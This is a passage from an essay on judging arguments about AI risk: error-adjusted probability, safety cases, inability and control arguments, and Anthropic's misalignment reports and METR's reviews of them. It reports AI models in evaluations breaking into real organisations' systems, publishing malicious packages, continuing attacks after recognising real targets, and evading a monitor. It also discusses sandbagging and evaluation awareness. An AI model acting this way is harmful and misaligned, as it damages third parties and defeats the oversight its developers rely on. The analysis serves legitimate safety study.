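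Researchers can also test parts of the theory directly, such as the claim that a model rewarded for cheating in training will learn to break other rules too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that had rewarded cheating or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, the retrained model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. Anthropic reports that eight ordinary Claude models never did. Another language model simulated the surroundings, and no such experiment can show what a superintelligence would do. But the theory would have lost support if the retrained model had behaved like the others, so this is the kind of test Barnett and colleagues ask for.

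### A named system or AI in general

Like the warning about the shuttle's seals, the case against the mail agent concerns a specific system. Anyone can list what the agent has access to, and testers can measure its abilities. The sceptics' criticisms apply much more strongly to an argument about what any sufficiently powerful AI would want, because there is no specific system to inspect.

| Criticism | The case against the mail agent | The case that superintelligence would kill everyone |
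|---|---|---|
| It makes no predictions that could fail | Attackers who can find planted weaknesses should be able to get a file out of the real agent | It makes few firm predictions about present models, though experiments can test parts of it |
| Its terms are vague | The settings show which files the agent can open | "Alien" preferences can cover most kinds of misbehaviour |
| It relies on analogy | Similar products have leaked data by the same route | It draws on evolution and human conflict |
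| Its probabilities have no basis | Testers can measure how often attacks succeed | There are no past cases to count |
| Developers can fix problems as they appear | They can repair the agent, but they can't recover a stolen file | This depends on whether the warning signs come early enough |

Many arguments fall between the two columns. METR's report on rogue deployments named the companies' agents and measured their skill, but it had to use much less settled methods to judge what might cause them to go rogue. Sometimes only a general argument is available. For example, a government deciding whether to allow a kind of system that nobody has built yet can't inspect its permissions. The criticisms are then a reason to treat any estimate of the probability of disaster as tentative, including a low one, because an unreliable estimate doesn't show that the probability is zero.

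### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Even a precise and specific argument may contain an error. An engineer who calculates the chance of an accident does so on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula that drops this assumption:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, so its readers have to estimate the rest.

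Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

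One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They sort mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made a mistake of theory when he calculated the Earth's age from how it cooled. He left out radioactivity, which nobody knew about yet, and made the planet far too young. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A calculation mistake lost NASA a spacecraft at Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric.

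Safety arguments in physics have had flaws too. One analysis put the risk that an American particle collider would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake. It did have a gap. It took the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. A corrected calculation, made after the collider had been running for five years, gave an even lower risk.

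The same formula applies to the mail agent. Suppose the company removes every tool that can send data out, and its engineers put the chance of a leak at 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also a 5 percent chance that they overlooked a route, and a 20 percent chance that a thief uses it if they did. The overall chance of a leak is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1 percent, which is a hundred times their estimate. Because nearly all of that 1 percent comes from the possible overlooked route, having somebody else look for one might change the result much more than refining the engineers' estimate would.

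Arguments for danger need the same correction. Suppose someone argues that a future AI has a 95 percent chance of destroying humanity. A reader who thinks the argument has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and who would put the risk at 5 percent if it isn't, should estimate the overall risk at 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 50 percent. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones.

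The mail agent could be dangerous in some way that the argument missed, so the 33 percent chance that all five premises are true understates the chance that the agent is dangerous. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous when the argument fails, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.1, or about 40 percent.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. As Reflective Altruism complains, someone who wanted to make an activity look dangerous could choose a large number. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of a mechanism by which a falling pencil could end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end it. There are plausible mechanisms by which AI agents could cause a catastrophe, but people will disagree about how much weight to give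 them. The formula is probably more useful for identifying which doubt matters most than for producing a final figure.

When independent arguments support the same conclusion, a mistake in one matters less. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. They also argued that if such black holes did not decay and could quickly consume the Earth, natural ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument is a reason to think the collider is safe even if the first is wrong.

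### The test environments that were not sealed

Anthropic had no such second argument for some of its tests in 2026. It was measuring its models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off, so that the safeguards would not hide what the models could do. Anthropic's argument that this would be safe was architectural and specific: the test environments had no internet connection, so a model could attack only the fictional companies inside them.

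In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

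The search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across it in August, in another set of runs with internet access, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

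This null result is much better than July's, partly because the four known incidents served as a check on the search. But finding all four is still compatible with a detection rate as low as 47 percent, and the people who designed the search knew what those incidents looked like. Using a model as the reviewer is also some cause for concern. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the worst of the incidents, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

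The four incidents involved seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the worst, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, apparently assuming it was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

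An internal research model behaved best. It broke into one outside system but stopped once it identified the target as real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

At first Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing was real. It revised this judgment in September. The models had explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. UK AISI found much the same when it replayed its own incident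 with Mythos 5.

In Ord and colleagues' terms, the safety argument had a flaw, and the chance of harm given the flaw was high. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their figure may overstate the danger.

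Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal any of this. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate for a model with an open connection may be higher, since many of the runs may not have had one. Still, the figure suggests that a few hundred clean runs could easily have reassured everyone. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

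The reasoning from the sealed environment was otherwise sound, but it depended on the premise that the environment was isolated, which nobody had checked. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In August the company acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It now requires testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor the run so that they can stop it. Verification alone would not be enough, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment through a flaw that nobody knew about.

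Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes later, milder cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. The company says these cases had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access makes safety depend less on how the models behave, provided somebody confirms that the access is gone.

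### GPT-2, a warning that looks overstated

Arguments for danger can also fail because of a premise that nobody has checked. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions over the following months. When it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

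GPT-2's writing now looks poor, and no wave of propaganda was traced to it after the full release. OpenAI was roughly right that the model could write passable text, but the premise that this would cause harm was weak. Nobody had measured how much work the model would save people who wanted to spread false stories. They could already write such stories easily, and a program that kept drifting off topic would not have helped them much.

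The evidence from 2019 is imperfect because the delay itself may have prevented some misuse, but that can't explain why so little happened after November. In OpenAI's defence, it presented the staged release as an experiment, and the headlines about an AI too dangerous to release came from journalists. The company also treated the absence of misuse as a reason to go ahead. The warning could therefore be shown to be wrong, and by the time it seemed to be, it had delayed the release by about nine months.

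### What to check in an argument

An argument deserves more trust if people can test its premises separately. For example, one person can check which files an AI mail agent can open while another measures how often attackers succeed, and neither has to accept the conclusion first. This is much harder with the claim that a superintelligence would have alien preferences, because it isn't clear what would count as alien in a model that exists today. People who want the claim taken seriously could start by acknowledging this difficulty.

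An argument made without a demonstration is also more reliable if its proponents say in advance what evidence would count against it. Ord and colleagues suggest checking the estimate for a rare disaster against the smaller, more common accidents that the same reasoning predicts. For example, if training teaches agents to put their score above their instructions, there should be many minor violations for every serious one. METR and Anthropic have both found many minor ones. If these became rarer as models became more capable, and monitoring had not got worse, the argument for expecting a serious one would be weaker.

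The last thing to look for is a single untested assumption on which the whole conclusion depends. One way to find it is to suppose that each premise is false in turn and see how much of the conclusion still holds. If Anthropic had supposed that the internet connection was open, it would have seen that almost nothing else protected the public from its models. OpenAI could have supposed that propagandists had little use for GPT-2, in which case most of the danger would have disappeared. Ord and colleagues recommend giving this job to a separate team of devil's advocates, since people who want a particular answer tend to overlook the premise it depends on.

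The case against the mail agent holds up fairly well under this test. Even if no attacker could ever trick the agent, it could still attach the wrong person's file to a reply. But the case would fail if the file store contained only brochures, so the head of security should check what is in it.

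## Safety cases and the claim that a system is too weak to do harm

The head of security has had to argue premise by premise that the mail agent is dangerous. The company could ask the sales director, who wants to launch it, for an equally explicit argument that it is safe, which engineers call a safety case. Carmakers, railways and nuclear plants have used safety cases for years, and researchers are now working out how to write them for AI. AI developers have mostly argued that their models are too weak to do serious harm, and their evidence is usually a test that found nothing.

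### What a safety case contains

A safety case has an objective, evidence, an argument that leads from the evidence to the objective, and a scope. For the mail agent, the objective might be to keep the chance that a personnel record leaves the company below 1 percent a year. The evidence would include the agent's settings and the results of the test week, and the scope would be this model, with these tools, in this mailbox. The argument would have to explain why a thief would fail where the testers did, since test results alone don't establish that.

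Clymer and colleagues divide making a safety case into six steps. The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy. It then replaces the vague promise that nothing terrible will happen with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting, for example that customers who can fine-tune the model will keep to the terms of service. Next it splits the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one agent and the filter that checks its output, and assesses whether each part could cause one of those outcomes on its own.

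The last step is to ask whether several parts could cause harm together. A company might clear one agent because it can read personnel records but can't send anything, and another because it can send e-mail but can't open files. If the two agents can message each other, they can still leak a record.

A safety case also covers a limited period and includes a limit on acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe as an example and recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. They want auditors to keep checking the case after launch and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

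### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds. One is the inability argument, that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A developer can't make this argument for the mail agent, since its job is to find and send files.

Someone making a control argument accepts that the system could do harm if nothing restrained it, but claims that the barriers around it would prevent that. They assume the model will try to do harm, and ask only whether its best attempt would get past the barriers. The company would be making a control argument if it removed every tool that can send data out.

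In a trustworthiness argument, the developer admits that the system could cause the harm but claims that it reliably behaves well. The developer would have to show that the agent ignores strangers' instructions in any e-mail, including kinds that no tester thought of. Real use may differ from the tests, perhaps because thieves try harder than testers, and some inputs that cause serious misbehavior may be too rare to turn up in testing.

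The fourth kind of argument is deference. If AI advisers proved at least as reliable as human experts at judging safety, a developer could cite their opinion, much as regulators cite experts now. This would first require a trustworthiness argument for the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as systems become more powerful. Inability is the simplest argument, because a model that can't do something won't do it, whatever its tendencies and however bad the filters, but it is also the first to stop working. The paper rates sixteen more specific arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work on very powerful systems. None gets the highest rating on all three.

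### An inability argument from top to bottom

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an inability argument about hacking would look like. UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, produced the template to spell out the reasoning developers were already using, often implicitly, when they called a model safe on the basis of its test scores.

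The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until a test can support them directly. In simplified form, one branch runs as follows:

1. Deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It creates none through familiar kinds of attack.
3. It can't help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
4. It can't bring a non-expert up to the apprentice's level on a set of practice tasks.
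5. In the tests, it didn't score above the apprentices.

The third claim describes an attacker, a method and a target, which Goemans and colleagues together call a risk model. A real safety case would have several risk models. The practice tasks in the fourth claim are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a specially built system to find a hidden piece of text. Testers can run the model on these tasks automatically, run it with a person supervising, or compare how people perform with and without it.

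Testers can observe only the fifth claim, which is a null result. Each claim above it needs a further assumption. The fourth follows from the fifth only if the developer tested the model properly, which includes dealing with poor elicitation and sandbagging. The third also assumes that the practice tasks resemble real attacks, and the second assumes that the developer picked the right risk models.

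The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. Nobody can test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest ones that could do harm. If the model can't manage those, it presumably can't manage harder ones. This is reasonable for people, who usually learn to pick simple locks before difficult ones, but a model's skills may not follow the same order. METR found agents that could complete weeks of programming work when progress was easy to check but were poor at anticipating an opponent. A model might therefore fail an exercise that beginners find easy and still be good at an attack that beginners never attempt.

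The safety case needs a separate branch for entirely new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a test for them in advance. In this branch, the developer promises to watch for such attacks after launch, and to revise the safety case and respond effectively if one appears. This works only if the developer can still act by then, so Goemans and colleagues say that developers who make a model's weights public may need more foresight from the start.

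The template uses the word "unacceptable" instead of a numerical limit, citing the lack of a known reliable way to turn test scores into a probability of harm. It leaves others to judge whether a risk is acceptable, which depends partly on the model's benefits.

No developer could honestly complete this branch for the strongest models. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in April 2026, which is well beyond what the apprentice standard was meant to rule out. The template is still useful for weaker models, and it shows what a developer assumes when making the same argument about another ability.

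### Defeaters, and how confident to be

A defeater is a reason a claim may not follow from its evidence. Goemans and colleagues include defeaters in the safety case so that reviewers can see how it might fail and what the developer has done about it. For the cyber template, one defeater is that users may connect the model to better software than the testers had. Another is that the apprentices who set the baseline may have been unusually good, which would make the model look weak.

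Listing defeaters helps a developer decide what to work on. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that the testing was competent at 95 percent, that the tasks resemble real attacks at 80 percent, that the risk models are the right ones at 90 percent, and that nothing important changes after launch at 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The whole argument then has about a 65 percent chance of being sound. Improving the testing enough to raise the first figure to 99 percent would bring the total only to about 68 percent, while making the tasks realistic enough to raise the second to 95 percent would bring it to about 77 percent. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad, so the remaining doubt isn't a probability of harm.

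Clymer and colleagues allow developers to assign a probability to each claim and combine these probabilities. The figures would come from personal judgement, so they are mainly useful for showing where two reviewers disagree.

UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which accompanied the paper, warns that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's results approach the threshold at which it would count as dangerous. Suppose that threshold is a score of 50 percent, and that scores differ from a model's real ability by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Models that score 10, 30 and 45 percent would all pass the test. The first has almost no chance of really being over the threshold, while the second has about a 2 percent chance and the third about a 31 percent chance.

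The error is also likely to grow. As models improve, UK AISI expects to become less sure that its tests represent the dangerous ability, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model isn't sandbagging. If the typical error in the example doubles to 20 points, the chance that a model scoring 30 percent is actually above the threshold rises from 2 percent to 16 percent. UK AISI therefore considers the template good enough for models of low ability, but says more capable ones will need more complex arguments, for example about safeguards against misuse.

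Safety engineers have criticised this line of work more broadly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers' attempts to learn from safety cases in other industries have significant limitations. It uses established methods to revisit existing safety-case sketches about deceptive models and dangerous weapons. Goemans and colleagues had written that the older literature offers only a foundation and may not transfer well to the most advanced AI. The two sides disagree about how much of the older method must change.

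The engineers have a good point, at least about breadth. The cyber template is for deciding whether a finished model may be deployed, whereas aircraft makers look for hazards while they can still change the design. UK AISI accepts that a full case would also have to cover things such as an organisation's safety culture and staff training. No test of a model's abilities would have revealed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor that left supposedly sealed test environments connected to the internet.

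### Anthropic's case about misalignment

Anthropic has made some of the most detailed arguments of this kind about real models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic was most confident that the risk was low for harms that would require long, reliable work without anybody noticing. METR, which had access to the unredacted text, says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the conclusion covered Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and future models within a stated scope.

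Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached much the same conclusion from three main claims. Experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for misaligned behaviour, had found none. And the model couldn't undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

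The third claim supports the second because a failure to find misalignment means little if the model could have hidden it, and Anthropic argued that the model was too weak to do so. Two apparently separate reasons for confidence therefore both depend on the model's weakness. If a later model becomes good at complex, covert work, Anthropic loses the argument that it can't do much harm, along with much of its reason to trust the behavioral tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally represented clearly, but called for more analysis in some places.

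Anthropic's August 2026 report contains eight claims about misalignment, which rest on different kinds of support. By then the company's most capable model was "Model 2", which staff used heavily. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release it.

| Main support | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Limited ability | 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
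| What tests and experience have found, or not found | 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| | 3. Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely |
| | 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low |
| Safeguards | 5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| | 6. They are somewhat likely to limit it from unknown pervasive misalignment |
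| Coverage of the analysis | 7. The list of threats is sufficient |
| | 8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

"Pervasive" misalignment affects behaviour over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears in so few situations that testers could plausibly miss it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the document, objects that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model would misbehave throughout its real use, yet its misalignment would still count as context-dependent. Anthropic's definitions make the third claim easier to defend, but the difficult cases then fall under the fourth, which Anthropic holds with less confidence.

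### How much each claim can support

Anthropic's evidence for the first claim is that its models do badly at several skills that secret wrongdoing would require: reasoning without writing their thoughts down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of what they write, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act. This is an inability argument that rests mostly on poor scores. A model that was good at hiding things might also score poorly, and Anthropic acknowledges this by listing among the report's limitations that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes. It also accepts that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false.

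Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for the third claim. Its experience with earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and its review of how it trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely". Anthropic argues that together these make it "very unlikely", a stronger conclusion than any one of them supports.

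Whether they do depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. For illustration, "unlikely" can mean 10 percent and "somewhat unlikely" 30 percent, with each line of evidence alone bringing an undecided person down from 50 percent to that figure. If the four are independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 0.2 percent, but if they would all be wrong for the same reason, the result is still about 10 percent. They probably overlap, because what Anthropic knows about its earlier models must come partly from assessments much like the latest one.

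Mowshowitz accepts the third claim for now but thinks evaluation awareness weakens the alignment assessment more than Anthropic acknowledges. A dangerously misaligned model would have more reason than a harmless one to behave well in a test, so the assessment would be least reliable in the case that matters most. He also warns that a company that knows what it will measure tends to improve the measured results. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment and published the review, in which Claude raised the same concern. Using Claude as a reviewer is a small step towards the fourth kind of safety argument, although Anthropic's staff still made the judgement.

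The claims about safeguards fit into a calculation. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum of the results for the three kinds of misalignment (known, unknown and pervasive, unknown and context-dependent). The formula is true by definition, as Mowshowitz says, but its factors are hard to estimate, particularly because the third depends on the first. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would normally prevent 60 percent of the harm. The remaining risk is then 0.4 percent of the full harm. But misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown has already got past every test and monitor the company uses. If safeguards would then prevent only 10 percent of the harm, the remaining risk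 is 0.9 percent, more than twice as high. Mowshowitz rejects the sixth claim on these grounds.

He also doubts the fifth claim, in which he takes Anthropic to be arguing that a model would have to think about a serious attack for so long that monitoring would catch it at least once. He replies that Anthropic didn't notice its models breaking into real systems until OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search old records. Those break-ins happened in test runs, whereas the fifth claim is mostly about use inside the company, so the comparison isn't exact. But it does show that models can plan at length in records that nobody reads.

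The seventh claim is about whether the list of dangers is complete. Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors for later models, copying itself out of the company and influencing decisions in major governments. It excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful, but that addressing it can't show that everything else is safe, because Anthropic prepared specifically for those eight dangers. His example is the damage OpenAI's agents did around the Hugging Face break-in. Much of that damage was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do, and an argument that a model is unlikely to cause harm on purpose doesn't cover side effects.

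### Why "very low" became "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, "but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating to low.

According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had grown, not because it had concluded that any of its eight claims was false. The company still judged that the claims together implied a very low risk. In the safety report for its later model Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes that uncertainty to the recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz adds that the total risk could hardly have been rated lower than "low" anyway, since the eighth claim rates one part of it as low.

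Ord and colleagues recommend this allowance for the possibility that an argument is mistaken. The incidents involved conduct that Anthropic's audits before release hadn't predicted, so they gave people less reason to trust the next audit. The evidence for doubt grew after the August report, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth incident in September.

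In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the misalignment section. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

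Jurkovic and colleagues had little way to check Anthropic's facts, but their reasons matter as much as their verdict. Of Anthropic's three main kinds of support, they relied most on limited ability, and each new model tends to weaken that support.

### When the tests of research ability ran out

Anthropic also assesses in its reports whether its models could take over research and development, because AI might then begin to improve itself faster than people can add protections. According to METR, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers at the company, so the risk that it or a weaker model would automate research in any field was very low.

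This is an inability argument with little testing to support it. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become saturated, meaning the model scored too well for the tests to show that it lacked an ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

In its May 2026 review, METR found serious problems with Anthropic's survey and the argument it supported. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers entirely.

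Even 16 clear answers of "no" from randomly chosen staff would be compatible with up to 17 percent of the whole staff thinking otherwise. This sampling error matters less than it seems to, because the question was what Opus 4.6 could do, and colleagues who use the same model for similar work will tend to share the same blind spots. A survey ten times as large would measure staff opinion much better but would not remove those blind spots.

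METR agreed with the original report's conclusion, but said it probably would have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

The absence of reports is also a null result, but a fairly informative one. Many people were using different methods to get as much work as possible out of the model. A company that automated a whole field of research would have strong reasons to publicize it, and its competitors would notice the results.

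The next model, Mythos 5, was harder to judge. Before its release in June 2026, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. METR couldn't find that limit without more hard tasks, because Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the results fitting the existing trend, a little private information from Anthropic, and the model's recognisable mistakes. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

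These are sensible grounds, but they give a different kind of assurance from a failed test. A trend predicts what a typical next model will do, so it would miss a sudden jump. The observed mistakes are more direct evidence, provided that users can't easily work around them.

### A threshold that may already be behind

By August, Anthropic had moved to a threshold based on the pace of research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the rate before AI began to help. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. It was less confident than before that its models fell short of the threshold, and its most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate.

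Such a threshold can capture the partial speed-up that METR said the February argument had missed, but the speed-up is very hard to measure. If programming takes up half of a research project and AI makes that half ten times as fast while everything else stays the same, the project takes 55 percent as long, and the pace rises by a factor of 1.8. If programming takes up 60 percent, the factor is 2.2. A modest error in estimating how researchers would have spent their time without AI can therefore change which side of its threshold the company falls on.

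The available measures of Model 2 also differed on how much it had improved. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. On a broader index of ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of normal progress. Someone could cite the index to argue that little had changed, or the substitution test to justify concern.

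Mowshowitz also notes that companies can change their thresholds. Anthropic revised this threshold's definition between its two reports. He finds the new wording acceptable, but he expects any leading developer to revise or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A claim that a model is below the danger level is much more convincing if the developer set that level before it knew the result.

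In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a developer sets an early-warning threshold below the level at which it expects catastrophe, so that it has time to respond. Crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger extra protections, so Anthropic and METR could agree that the danger in July was low and still disagree about whether those protections were already due.

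### Being right and having good reasons

METR's review in May considered separately whether Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 was right and whether the evidence for it was adequate, two questions that people tend to merge when an assessment turns out well. METR agreed that the model very probably posed little risk of automating research, but found the evidence that Anthropic gave in February inadequate. Much of what later made the conclusion credible didn't exist when Anthropic published it.

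A method that gives a correct answer can still deserve criticism, because the developer will use it again for its next model and a poor method can produce correct answers for a long time. Suppose an assessor rates every new model "very low risk" without looking at it. If the first nine models are harmless, the assessor has a perfect record, but that record provides no information about the tenth. Jurkovic and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern when they doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would produce a rating of "low" for a dangerous model as well as for a safe one, the rating has a likelihood ratio near 1.

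A developer could test its assessment process by giving reviewers the records of a model that another team had secretly trained to misbehave, mixed in with the records of ordinary models, and checking whether they rated it as more dangerous. This would be expensive, but it would provide some evidence that a reassuring rating depends on the model being assessed. A run of correct ratings can't provide that evidence if every model assessed is safe.

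The opposite mistake is to treat a bad argument for safety as evidence of danger. A poor survey of 16 people doesn't make Opus 4.6 more capable of research. When METR found the survey inadequate, it looked for better evidence elsewhere, and what it found supported Anthropic's conclusion. A company that has to decide before such evidence is available can't know what it will show. The company can delay, use the model under tighter restrictions or accept the uncertainty openly, and the best choice depends on how serious a mistake in each direction would be.

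Some people can also have better grounds than others for believing the same conclusion. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together. METR's staff have weighed that evidence themselves, but outside readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

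## Control evaluations

If a model is too strong for an inability argument, its developer can argue instead that the safeguards around it would prevent harm. A control evaluation tests that claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as an extension of the misuse tests developers already run, in which testers play a malicious user. In a control evaluation, the testers prompt or fine-tune the model itself to try to cause harm, or a harmless substitute for it, and see how far it gets.

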